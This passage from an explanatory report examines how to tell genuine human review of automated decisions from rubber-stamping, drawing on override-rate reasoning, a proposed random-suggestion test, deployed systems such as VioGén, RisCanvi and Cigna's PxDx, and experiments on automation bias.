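A one-sided rule also assumes that a mistaken approval does little harm. That is plausible for a visitor with a clean record. A mistaken waiver costs public money and is unfair to people in the same position who repaid, although the sums may be small enough to accept. The assumption does not hold when there is not enough for everyone. Nowak's tool plans within a fixed budget, so a household near the end of the queue may get nothing without anyone having rejected it. The order of the queue then determines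 who gets help, and a person who only approves names from the top has not made that decision.

### Who decides that a case needs no judgment

All these laws let someone declare in advance that a type of case needs no individual judgment. They differ in who can declare this and in what the parent could do about a mistake.

| Law | Who decides in advance | What the person affected can do |
|---|---|---|
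| German Administrative Procedure Act | The legislature, by a specific provision | Challenge the decision as unlawful |
| German tax code | The tax administration | Ask for an official in the tax return |
| Finnish Administrative Procedure Act | The authority, in rules it writes beforehand | Request a free review by an official |
| Austrian law of 2026 | A ministry or authority, by regulation | Object within two weeks, after which a person decides |

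A legislature that chooses which matters to automate decides in public and answers to voters, but it cannot foresee much about individual families. An agency knows its cases well, but it saves money whenever it concludes that they need no judgment. Publishing the list of automated matters, as Austria requires, at least lets outsiders object before the first letters go out.

Suppose the benefits agency decides that debts under 5,000 euros never need individual consideration if someone in the household earns a wage. The parent has a job and owes 3,000 euros, so the software sends a demand. If the agency was right about most such households but wrong about this one, an objection works well, because an official opens the file, sees that the wage barely covers the rent, and decides again.

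An objection works less well if the agency was wrong about the whole category. The official who receives it may have written the list, or may have instructions that earning a wage rules out hardship. The parent then gets a human decision that repeats the software's. This happened to the Dutch parents. They could object and go to court, but they lost because everyone who reviewed their cases read the law the same way.

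Correcting that kind of mistake requires someone with the authority to change the category. An agency could give this task to a small team and ask it to check, in a random sample of automated cases, whether the law required each outcome. Checking only whether the software followed the agency's rules would not be enough, because in the parent's case it did. If the team found that hardship can matter even in a household with a wage, the agency could remove the category from its list and reopen the old demands. Caseworkers would keep telling parents that nothing could be done until the agency made that change.

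## Telling rubber-stamping from genuine agreement

Sending the overpaid parent's file to a caseworker achieves little if the caseworker approves the software's proposal without reading the file. From the outside, an office where this happens looks much like one where caseworkers read every file and agree with the software, because both approve nearly all of the software's proposals.

A reviewer rubber-stamps an output by approving it without judging the case, regardless of how often they agree with the system. A caseworker who reads the parent's file, weighs the rent against the public money and approves recovery has not rubber-stamped the decision, even if they also approved recovery in the last hundred cases. Clicking "approve" without opening the file is rubber-stamping, even if the law required recovery. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information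 Commissioner's Office (ICO), similarly says that a person's involvement does not count if they apply the system's result without considering whether it was appropriate.

### What an override rate can show

Suppose that 1,000 files each have one right answer and that the software proposes it in 950 of them. A perfect reviewer would override the other 50 proposals, or 5 per cent. A reviewer who overrode 50 proposals at random would have the same override rate, but would on average catch two or three mistakes and override 47 or 48 correct proposals.

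A reviewer's override rate is poor evidence of how careful the reviewer is. Good reviewers override a system less often the better it is, and frequent overrides may not correct its mistakes. American federal officers who supervise people after a conviction may override the risk category that an assessment tool assigns. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, found that these overrides moved people between categories without improving the predictions. An agency therefore has to check whether reviewers override the system where it is wrong, which it can do only if it later learns the right answers.

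In an open case, the law allows either outcome, so a high rate of agreement cannot be explained by the software being right. Suppose caseworkers who see no proposal recover the money in half of such files and waive it in the other half, and nothing in the files predicts which. Reviewers who judged for themselves would then match the software half the time, whatever it proposed. If reviewers overrode only 5 per cent of proposals, the most likely explanation would be that the proposals were determining the outcomes.

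But this depends on knowing how caseworkers decide without the software. If an office recovers the money in 95 per cent of open cases out of habit, and its software always proposes recovery, the override rate will also be 5 per cent, even though nobody deferred to the software. An experiment can distinguish these two offices.

### A test with random suggestions

The agency takes 1,000 closed files in which its lawyers agree the law didn't settle the outcome, and removes the original decisions. It then marks each file "recover" or "waive" by coin toss. Reviewers decide the files as they would in an ordinary week, treating the marks as the software's proposals.

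About 500 files received each suggestion. Because chance alone determined which suggestion a file received, both groups should contain a similar mix of rents, debts and children. A panel of independent judges who see no suggestions should therefore choose recovery about equally often in both groups.

If reviewers follow the suggestion 95 per cent of the time, they will choose recovery in 475 of the 500 files marked "recover" and in 25 of the 500 marked "waive". The recovery rates are 95 and 5 per cent, a gap of 90 percentage points. Differences between the families cannot explain a gap that large, so it measures the suggestion's influence.

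Suppose reviewers copy the suggestion in a share *k* of the files and judge the rest for themselves, choosing recovery with probability *p*. Their recovery rate is *k* + (1 − *k*)*p* in the group marked "recover" and (1 − *k*)*p* in the group marked "waive", so the gap between the two rates is *k*. A gap of 90 points therefore means that reviewers copied the suggestion in 90 per cent of the files and judged the other 10 per cent independently. They happened to agree with the suggestion in half of those, which brings total agreement to 95 per cent.

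Here are the results for three imaginary offices. The last column gives the override rate the agency would see in ordinary work if its software always proposed recovery.

| Office | Recovers when the file says "recover" | Recovers when it says "waive" | Gap | Ordinary override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the suggestion | 95% | 5% | 90 points | 5% |
| Recovers by convention | 95% | 95% | 0 | 5% |
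| Judges independently and splits evenly | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |

The office that follows suggestions and the office with a convention have the same ordinary statistics, but the test immediately distinguishes them. Small gaps need more caution because, in an office that splits evenly, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about six percentage points with 500 files in each group.

A gap of zero does not prove that anyone judged the files. Caseworkers may share a convention of recovering every such debt and follow it without opening the folder, which replaces judgment as completely as software can. Recruiting the independent judges from outside the office helps reveal such conventions. If those judges split evenly over files in which the office nearly always recovers the debt, the agency has found a convention it may not have known about.

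A large gap does not prove that nobody read the files either. A careful caseworker who finds recovery and a waiver equally justified must still decide, and may let the suggestion break the tie. That isn't rubber-stamping, but it does mean that whoever configured the software chose the outcome for the parent.

The agency could test whether reviewers are reading the files by mixing in some with plainly unlawful suggestions, such as "recover" where recovery would certainly lead to an eviction. Reviewers who approve most of these suggestions are probably rubber-stamping. If they reject them but follow the suggestions in open files, they are reading and then deferring.

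Reviewers who know they are being tested on closed files may hurry because nothing is at stake, or take unusual care because somebody is watching. Not telling them would make the results more realistic, but it would deceive the agency's own staff. A reasonable compromise is to announce that such tests happen from time to time and to explain each one afterwards.

The agency should not run the test on live cases. If reviewers follow 95 per cent of suggestions, a coin toss would largely decide which families repay 3,000 euros, and a statute that requires a judgement on whether recovery is "unreasonable" does not permit that. In a test on closed files, the toss does not affect any family's outcome. A large gap would still raise doubts about the real demands issued through the same process.

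### Agreement in Poland, Spain and Catalonia

The best-known figures on deployed systems are agreement rates, which have all the weaknesses just described. Sometimes other evidence makes up for them.

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. The software scored the answers to 24 questions and proposed a profile, and staff could accept or change it. According to *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems, early statistics showed that staff changed the proposed profile in just under 1 in 100 cases. In other figures, the rate was below 4 per cent.

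The choice of profile was often open. Under the legislation set out in Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r* (2018), a judgment of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, the statute required only that a profile give the range of help appropriate to the person's needs, and a regulation listed factors to consider, such as readiness to adapt to the labour market. Two conscientious advisers could easily have put the same person in different profiles, so agreement in 96 to 99 per cent of cases needs explaining.

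According to AlgorithmWatch, staff accepted the software's results mainly because they lacked time to consider them in detail, and also because they feared what supervisors would do if someone later questioned a change. This is evidence of rubber-stamping. The job centres were not enthusiastic about the tool either. Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, writes that profiling became routine over time. In a ministry survey of 327 offices in 2016, 44.6 per cent said that profiling did not help them direct assistance better, and 80.1 per cent wanted the rules changed. However, many of the complaints were about how little help each profile allowed, and an adviser could make that complaint while agreeing with the software about which profile a person belonged in.

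Staff also exercised some judgment that the low override rate didn't capture. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that staff who were critical of the algorithm were reluctant to override it but sometimes worked around it. For instance, an adviser could pick the answers that would lead to the desired profile, and the result would be counted as agreement. Practice also varied between offices. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer effectively decided, while in others its result was one part of a wider assessment. The Polish record does show rubber-stamping, but we can't tell from the override rate how much there was.

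Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. The police use the estimate to decide how much protection to give her. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing group Eticas, reports that officers leave the score unchanged 95 per cent of the time and concludes that they are delegating their decisions to the system. That figure comes from a 2014 study. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that officials still gave a rate of about 95 per cent ten years later, but they may have been repeating the old number.

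Whether a man will attack again is a question of fact, so most of that agreement would be justified if the scores were accurate. But VioGén's scores were far from perfect. The Star reports that about 8 per cent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 per cent of those rated at low risk said they had been harmed again. Of 98 women whose killings a judicial review examined, the system had rated 55 at negligible or low risk. These figures are a strong reason to want careful reviewers, but they don't show whether the officers were careful, because even a careful officer could not have known which women's scores were too low.

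Eticas also cites research suggesting that officers question the score less when they have more work. That would point to rubber-stamping, since a heavier workload does not make the score more accurate, but Eticas could not check this because it had no access to the system's data. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* mentions only that officers can raise a score by hand. If they cannot lower one, the 95 per cent includes some officers who thought the score was too high. The public record on VioGén does not show why officers keep the scores.

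The same percentage appears in Catalonia, where prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate risks such as reoffending. The result informs decisions about temporary leave and parole. About 100 staff, known as validators, decide whether the risk level is right. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, an official says that the tool's result matches the validators' decision in at least 95 per cent of cases. Eticas writes that staff mostly seem to accept the result by default.

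The percentage alone doesn't establish that. Prison staff interview the prisoner and assess up to 43 items before the software calculates anything, so the score already reflects a good deal of human judgment. Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied the tool, considers it about as accurate as human experts, which would justify a lot of agreement. This may not be a high standard, since an outside investigator quoted by AlgorithmWatch calculated from official data that more than four in five predictions of reoffending were wrong. Castillo Ocaranza also finds that the tool tends to be more lenient than prison officials. If officials would be stricter on their own, 95 per cent agreement suggests that some of them change their minds because of the score.

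Professionals in focus groups for *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) saw such tools as useful for training, standardising assessments and double-checking difficult cases. Double-checking a case is not rubber-stamping it, though what people say in a focus group may differ from what they do at work. This evidence therefore shows that validators agree with RisCanvi, but not whether they are rubber-stamping its scores. Better evidence may already exist in the justice ministry data from 2015 to 2020 that the audit firm Dribia used to look for bias in the scores, according to Euronews (2024). If those data record the validators' changes, researchers could check whether the changes corrected the tool's mistakes.

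### Denied claims and rejected applicants

How long a reviewer spends on a case is more revealing than how often the reviewer agrees with the system. In 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna, an American health insurer, denied claims in bulk using PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system that checks the treatment on a claim against the patient's diagnosis. NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025) says that PxDx denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, and that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica and the law firm suing Cigna concluded that doctors could work at that speed only by confirming the system's decisions in bulk, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023).

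Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. If the figure is right, the doctors were rubber-stamping, even if every denial was correct under the patient's policy.

In Becker's *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*, a Cigna spokesperson calls this account a mischaracterisation and says the process speeds up payment for routine, low-cost screenings and leaves the company's doctors more time for complex reviews. The plaintiffs' *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that doctors signed off on denials in batches without any real involvement. In its answer to the court, Cigna (2025) denied even that PxDx is an "algorithm".

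On 31 March 2025, a federal court in California allowed the class action against Cigna to go ahead. It dismissed the claims of three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not evaluated their cases. The allegations describe rubber-stamping in unusual detail, but the court did not decide whether they are true. Courthouse News explains that a judge at this stage asks only whether the claims are plausible.

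The ICO's 2026 findings on recruitment are firmer because the regulator looked at what hiring managers did with individual applications. Employers used software to score each applicant's suitability. Most believed the software only supported their decisions, since a manager reviewed the scores and chose who went through to the next stage. The ICO concluded that, in practice, employers were making solely automated decisions. Managers with many applications concentrated on the highest scorers, and the ICO frequently saw evidence that they were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of the lowest scorers.

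In one of the ICO's case studies, software labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but only glances at the red candidates before rejecting them. The ICO calls this rubber-stamping, even though a person enters each rejection.

An overall override rate could hide rubber-stamping. Suppose the software labels 20 candidates green and 80 red. The manager reads the green applications carefully and rejects ten of them, then rejects all the red ones at a glance. The manager has overridden 10 per cent of the software's recommendations, which looks like independent judgment, but nobody has assessed the 80 red applications. The ICO therefore expects employers to make human involvement meaningful for every candidate, or to treat the decisions as automated and provide the legal safeguards.

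Whether someone is suitable for a job can be as open a question as whether it is reasonable to recover a debt. Recruiters set the weights for qualities such as adaptability and resourcefulness, and another recruiter might sensibly have chosen different weights that turned some red ratings green. The ICO does not accept that human involvement in designing the scores makes up for the missing review, because the design happens long before anyone decides about a particular applicant. Its findings establish that rubber-stamping happens in British recruitment, but they give no count of the managers who do it.

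### Incentives against overriding

Reviewers sometimes defer to machines for psychological reasons, but organisations also give them practical reasons not to override. In Poland, staff had to write a justification only if they chose a different profile from the software's. Under the same rule, the overpaid parent's caseworker could approve recovery with one click but would have to write a paragraph to justify a waiver. If the law allows both options and the caseworker finds neither better, they may choose recovery just to avoid writing the paragraph.

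The agency could remove this imbalance by requiring reasons for every decision, as Citron proposes for benefits software. Or it could ask caseworkers to record a provisional decision before they see the software's proposal. That would take longer, but the agency could see how often the proposal changes a caseworker's mind, without using random suggestions.

Fear of blame works in a similar way. An adviser who accepts the computer's answer can blame the computer if something goes wrong, whereas one who overrides it has to defend the choice alone. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveys 41 policies and argues that they let agencies and software vendors push responsibility for an algorithm's failures onto front-line staff. Staff who expect this can sensibly protect themselves by following the algorithm. But fear of blame can also be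 a reason to override the software. A Spanish officer who leaves a low score in place before a killing will probably be blamed more than one who raised a score unnecessarily, yet officers apparently change few scores, so fear of blame cannot be the whole explanation there.

Managers' targets push reviewers towards a particular outcome, whether or not the software proposes it. Flaszyńska describes bonuses for Polish job centres that got many people into work, which drew staff towards clients who were easy to place. In a benefits agency, a target for recovered money would lower the override rate if the software proposed recovery and raise it if the software proposed waivers. In the test with random suggestions, a target would tend to raise the recovery rate in both groups, so it could do a great deal of harm without producing a gap between them.

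Organisations have an incentive to add a reviewer without looking closely at what the reviewer does because, as Shoosmiths points out, a person in the process can help them stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Shoosmiths also lists what counted in an organisation's favour in a recent Austrian case: it trained its advisers to assess cases independently, routinely scrutinised results, kept records, and discussed outcomes with the people concerned, who could also ask for an independent review.

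These measures probably make real judgment more likely, and a court can verify them fairly easily. But an office could adopt all of them and still follow 95 per cent of random suggestions. Green would require agencies to publish evidence that their form of human oversight works and to obtain public approval before they use an algorithm. For open cases, the test on closed files could provide some of that evidence.

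## Automation bias in experiments

An agency can learn how its own caseworkers respond to automated suggestions by putting random suggestions on closed files. Researchers have run similar experiments on radiologists, police officers, bank staff and others, often by making some of the machine's suggestions wrong and counting how many of the wrong ones people accept.

Automation bias means giving a machine's output too much weight. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that result, commission and omission. A commission error means acting on wrong advice and overlooking information that contradicts it. For example, the software proposes recovering the 3,000 euros, and the caseworker approves even though the parent's file contains an eviction notice. An omission error means missing a problem because the machine did not flag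 it. If the software normally flags hardship but does not flag this family, the caseworker may not look for it.

In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military, and traced over-reliance on them to limited attention. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they showed that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when their mental workload is high.

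### Reasonable trust, anchoring and ignored advice

A person can accept a wrong suggestion without being biased. Suppose the software is right in 95 files out of 100 and a caseworker working alone is right in 80. A caseworker who has no other information and accepts every suggestion will make five mistakes instead of 20. This trust is reasonable, but it becomes automation bias when the caseworker has, or could easily get, information showing that a suggestion is wrong and accepts it anyway.

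People also make the opposite error and ignore good advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause this. A caseworker who has seen the software wrongly flag a dead man for fraud may override its sensible proposals for months.

Anchoring is a different effect, in which an estimate drifts towards a number the person has just seen, wherever it came from. A caseworker might set the parent's instalments at 140 euros a month after seeing 150 on the screen, when they would otherwise have chosen 80. A figure a colleague had written on the file might have had the same effect. To find out whether it matters that advice comes from a machine, researchers have to compare it with identical advice from a person.

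*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) separates the two effects in an experiment on medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. It counts automation bias only where an expert's initial estimate was on the correct side of a 25 per cent threshold and the expert then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent, while in 29 others the AI corrected a mistake. The 560 include assessments where the AI's advice was right, so the 7 per cent does not measure how likely an expert is to accept wrong advice. Time pressure left the rate about the same but made the experts' errors larger.

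### Wrong suggestions for radiologists

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had simulated it. To establish trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

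| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Estimate for all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column applies the two percentages to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Someone who accepted all 40 without looking would have scored 70 per cent, which is better than the inexperienced radiologists did. They followed most of the wrong suggestions but also departed from about a fifth of the right ones. Their problem seems to have been judging when to trust the machine, more than trusting it too much overall.

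These figures compare mammograms that had right suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones, so we can't tell from them how the radiologists would have done alone. In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

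Experience protected people in both studies, though only partly in the first. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports similar results from a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct recommendations helped them a great deal, and wrong ones pushed their accuracy below its unaided level.

### Good advice that experts waste

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found nearly the reverse. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI. The AI, an image classifier from 2019, was more accurate than 78 per cent of them. Seeing its predictions moved their assessments about 18 per cent closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, did help.

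The flat average combines gains and losses. Radiologists did better when the AI predicted with high confidence that a disease was absent and worse when its prediction was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own view, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although both opinions came partly from the same X-ray. Similarly, a colleague who reads the same bank statement and agrees with you makes you surer that you read it correctly but gives you no new information about the parent's savings.

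The first trials with language models also found that doctors made poor use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes one from 2024, in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a model now long out of date, scored a median of 76 per cent and those without it 74, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes more encouraging results from later trials. In one, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care, though more slowly, and in another, from 2026, AI improved diagnosis. Neither trial established that a physician with a model does better than the model alone. The title of *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) also indicates that physicians can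 become more accurate with a model and still trust it when they shouldn't.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, corrected for small samples.

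The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made things worse than leaving the AI alone (g = −0.54). One research team in the sample happened to find both patterns with the same experimental design:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
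| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the machine is wrong. This would also explain the results for experienced radiologists. It would be a problem for any agency that adds reviewers because its software now outperforms them, since those reviewers would be the least able to find the software's remaining mistakes.

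The pattern also holds for newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.35). This loss is larger than the earlier one, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference doesn't show that the loss has grown. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

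### Child-welfare scores and Dutch officials

Participants in these medical studies look at images or written cases. Officials who make decisions about families often have other sources of information and sometimes use them well.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software shows staff a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. After its launch in 2016, a technical fault fed wrong data into the model, and staff saw some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, and around 30 per cent of the others. Staff were probably right to investigate more of the cases whose scores were too low, because more than half of the families investigated in those cases went on to receive services,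 compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families.

Staff coped less well with scores that were too high. The software marked the riskiest cases for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to override this. They investigated 66 per cent of all marked cases and 57 per cent of those marked in error.

Nobody assigned the faulty scores at random, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, and most of the errors were small. But the decisions were real and very important. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could look up the correct records in another system and had learned the job before the software existed. Recruits who have never worked without a score might not do as well.

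In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments on public decisions, conducted in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, which is evidence against the idea that people especially defer to machines. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. This is selective adherence, in which people follow advice when it fits what they already believe.

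The third experiment, run shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, involved 1,345 civil servants. They didn't defer to the algorithm either, and they showed no selective adherence. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, it is hard to say how long the effect will last.

*‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers followed a mock policing system when its advice agreed with their professional intuition. This tendency gives some protection against faulty software, but it also means fair software will do little to correct officers' unfair judgments.

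Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied this problem for the EU's Joint Research Centre, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI that discriminated or from one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either AI, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the first. The fair AI reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Centre's own account, says that the professionals largely ignored the advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasises that they followed fair and unfair advice alike. Both can be true if the professionals followed only a few recommendations and did so regardless of whether the AI was fair.

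### Why the results conflict

The findings conflict partly because each team compared different things. Dratsch and colleagues looked separately at wrong suggestions, where deference does harm. Agarwal and colleagues averaged over all predictions, most of which came from an AI that outperformed the people it advised. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from a machine with advice from a human. The same caseworker could accept many wrong suggestions, make too little use of many correct ones, and respond no differently to advice from a human colleague.

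The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if a correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Overriding the system also took extra work for the Polish job-centre staff, who had to justify only their overrides.

The Allegheny staff may have checked more carefully when the decision was important, but a loan experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School, described in Rand (2026), points the other way. Participants acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for 10,000 dollars. Many chose not to see why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another, even though the explanation might have revealed the influence of race or gender. They skipped it most often when their own bonus depended on repayment. A reviewer's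 stake in a decision can evidently differ from that of the person whose case it is.

Laboratory experiments may also overstate automation bias at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where a chatbot helped prepare consultations. If doctors had copied its assessments, their notes should have differed from those of doctors without it, but a classifier could tell the two sets apart little better than chance. This is some evidence that doctors did not copy the chatbot, although the notes would also look alike if it mostly suggested what doctors would have written anyway.

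### Reasons written by language models

Until recently, most machine advice was a number or a label. A language model can add a paragraph of reasons, which might help a reviewer find mistakes.

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) asked 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, to decide which of 48 entries to a competition for ideas to improve health care should go through to the next round. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw a recommendation from GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons. Evaluators with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry than those who worked alone.

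Adding reasons to the AI's recommendations made no significant difference for objective criteria. But when the AI recommended rejection on subjective grounds, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with reasons. Experts were swayed as much as everyone else. In this study, "expert" meant someone connected with the organisation running the competition, so this result may be weak evidence about people with deep professional experience.

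A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), found that the written reasons did not improve decisions over bare recommendations. In the newest version, quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), only the bare recommendations improved decisions. The reasons made evaluators less likely to override the AI when it was wrong, and the evaluators rejected more entries that an independent expert panel would have kept. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that written explanations increased reliance on AI, even when it was wrong, without improving accuracy.

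The evidence on explanations is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no effect of explanations in their 2024 analysis, but in their 2026 analysis AI helped people more when it gave an explanation. They warn that the 2026 result is exploratory, since studies with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. More usefully, *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task yourself. A caseworker can check "The statement of 3 March shows savings of 20,000 euros" in a minute, but has nothing to look up for "Recovery strikes a fair balance between the family and the public", which may sound just as good.

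### Judging first, hiding the suggestion and training

If a caseworker decides before seeing the software's proposal, the proposal cannot shape that first decision. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance, but deciding first doesn't make people good at using advice. Some of the tumour experts abandoned a correct initial estimate after seeing the AI's. In one part of the X-ray study, 35 radiologists assessed each patient without AI and then with it, and Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that this order changed the quality of diagnosis. The 2026 medical trial in *AI Consilium* compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion, and both did better than conventional resources.

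An agency could go further and hide some suggestions from reviewers altogether. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which arrangement would work best for each patient, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. For most patients, the best arrangement was either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. Showing the prediction to the radiologist was rarely best, unless radiologists could learn to combine it properly with their own view. This supports sending only some cases to reviewers, without the AI's suggestion, at least for questions where the goal is accuracy.

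Dividing the task is another way to keep the software's opinion away from the part a person decides, as Florida did with hardship. In the 2026 meta-analysis, combinations of people and AI did better where each handled different parts of the work. The 2024 analysis included only three such experiments, and their average gain could have been due to chance.

Training has had mixed results. Agarwal and colleagues showed their radiologists fifty example cases with the AI's output, told them how accurate it was and tested their understanding, but the radiologists still misused it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes recent work suggesting that physicians benefit more from language models if they receive training in AI. But in a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians who had completed such training still made worse diagnoses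 when some of the model's suggestions were deliberately wrong. Practice with feedback on the mistakes a particular system makes is probably more useful than general warnings that software can err, though none of these trials compared the two.

### Experiments without an answer key

Nearly all these experiments score people against a right answer. Sometimes that answer is itself a judgment. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, averaged the opinions of five specialists because many chest conditions have no definitive test. This is sensible for a disease, which the patient either has or does not have, but it would not work for the overpaid parent. If three of five senior caseworkers favoured recovery, a reviewer who chose a waiver would be scored as wrong, even though the law allows a waiver.

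The definition of automation bias has the same difficulty because it depends on the machine's reliability, which researchers cannot measure in open cases. They can still measure how much the machine's proposal changes people's decisions, but they cannot use the machine's accuracy to judge whether that effect is too large. The objection to the effect would have to be that the law gave the choice to the reviewer.

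Some studies come close to testing indeterminate cases. Reviewers judged the competition entries partly on subjective criteria, on which people can reasonably differ, and written reasons had their clearest effect on those criteria. Lane and colleagues used an expert panel to judge the quality of the decisions, which raises the problem of the five caseworkers again. The hiring and lending study avoided this problem by measuring discrimination. An agency could also measure discrimination in indeterminate cases, since nationality must not influence the choice.

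In the loan experiment, many participants avoided information that would have forced them to weigh money against fairness. A caseworker might use the system's proposal to avoid a similar judgment, because approving "recover" is easier than deciding what a family's livelihood is worth.

Experiments with moral dilemmas come closest to directly testing automation bias in normatively indeterminate cases. In 2023 Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl gave 767 Americans a version of the trolley problem, which asks whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Before answering, participants read advice written by ChatGPT that argued either for or against the sacrifice. The advice shifted their judgments toward the side it argued for, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. The researchers did not need a correct answer to measure this effect, because they compared people who had read opposite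 advice. An agency could make the same comparison by attaching random suggestions to closed files.

Judging an imaginary tram dilemma differs greatly from deciding a case about 3,000 euros, and trained officials who know the statute may be harder to sway. It is also unclear whether the participants deferred to the chatbot or found its arguments convincing. But about 80 per cent of them said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, which cannot have been true of them all. An agency will therefore not find out by asking its caseworkers whether its software influences open decisions.

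## Large caseloads: time per case, consistency, and deciding by class

Reviewers can judge an open case for themselves only if they have time to read the file. The time available follows from simple arithmetic:

minutes per case = total reviewer minutes / (number of cases × escalation rate)

Ten reviewers who each spend 1,500 hours a year on files have 900,000 minutes between them.

| Cases per year | Escalation rate | Cases escalated | Time for each |
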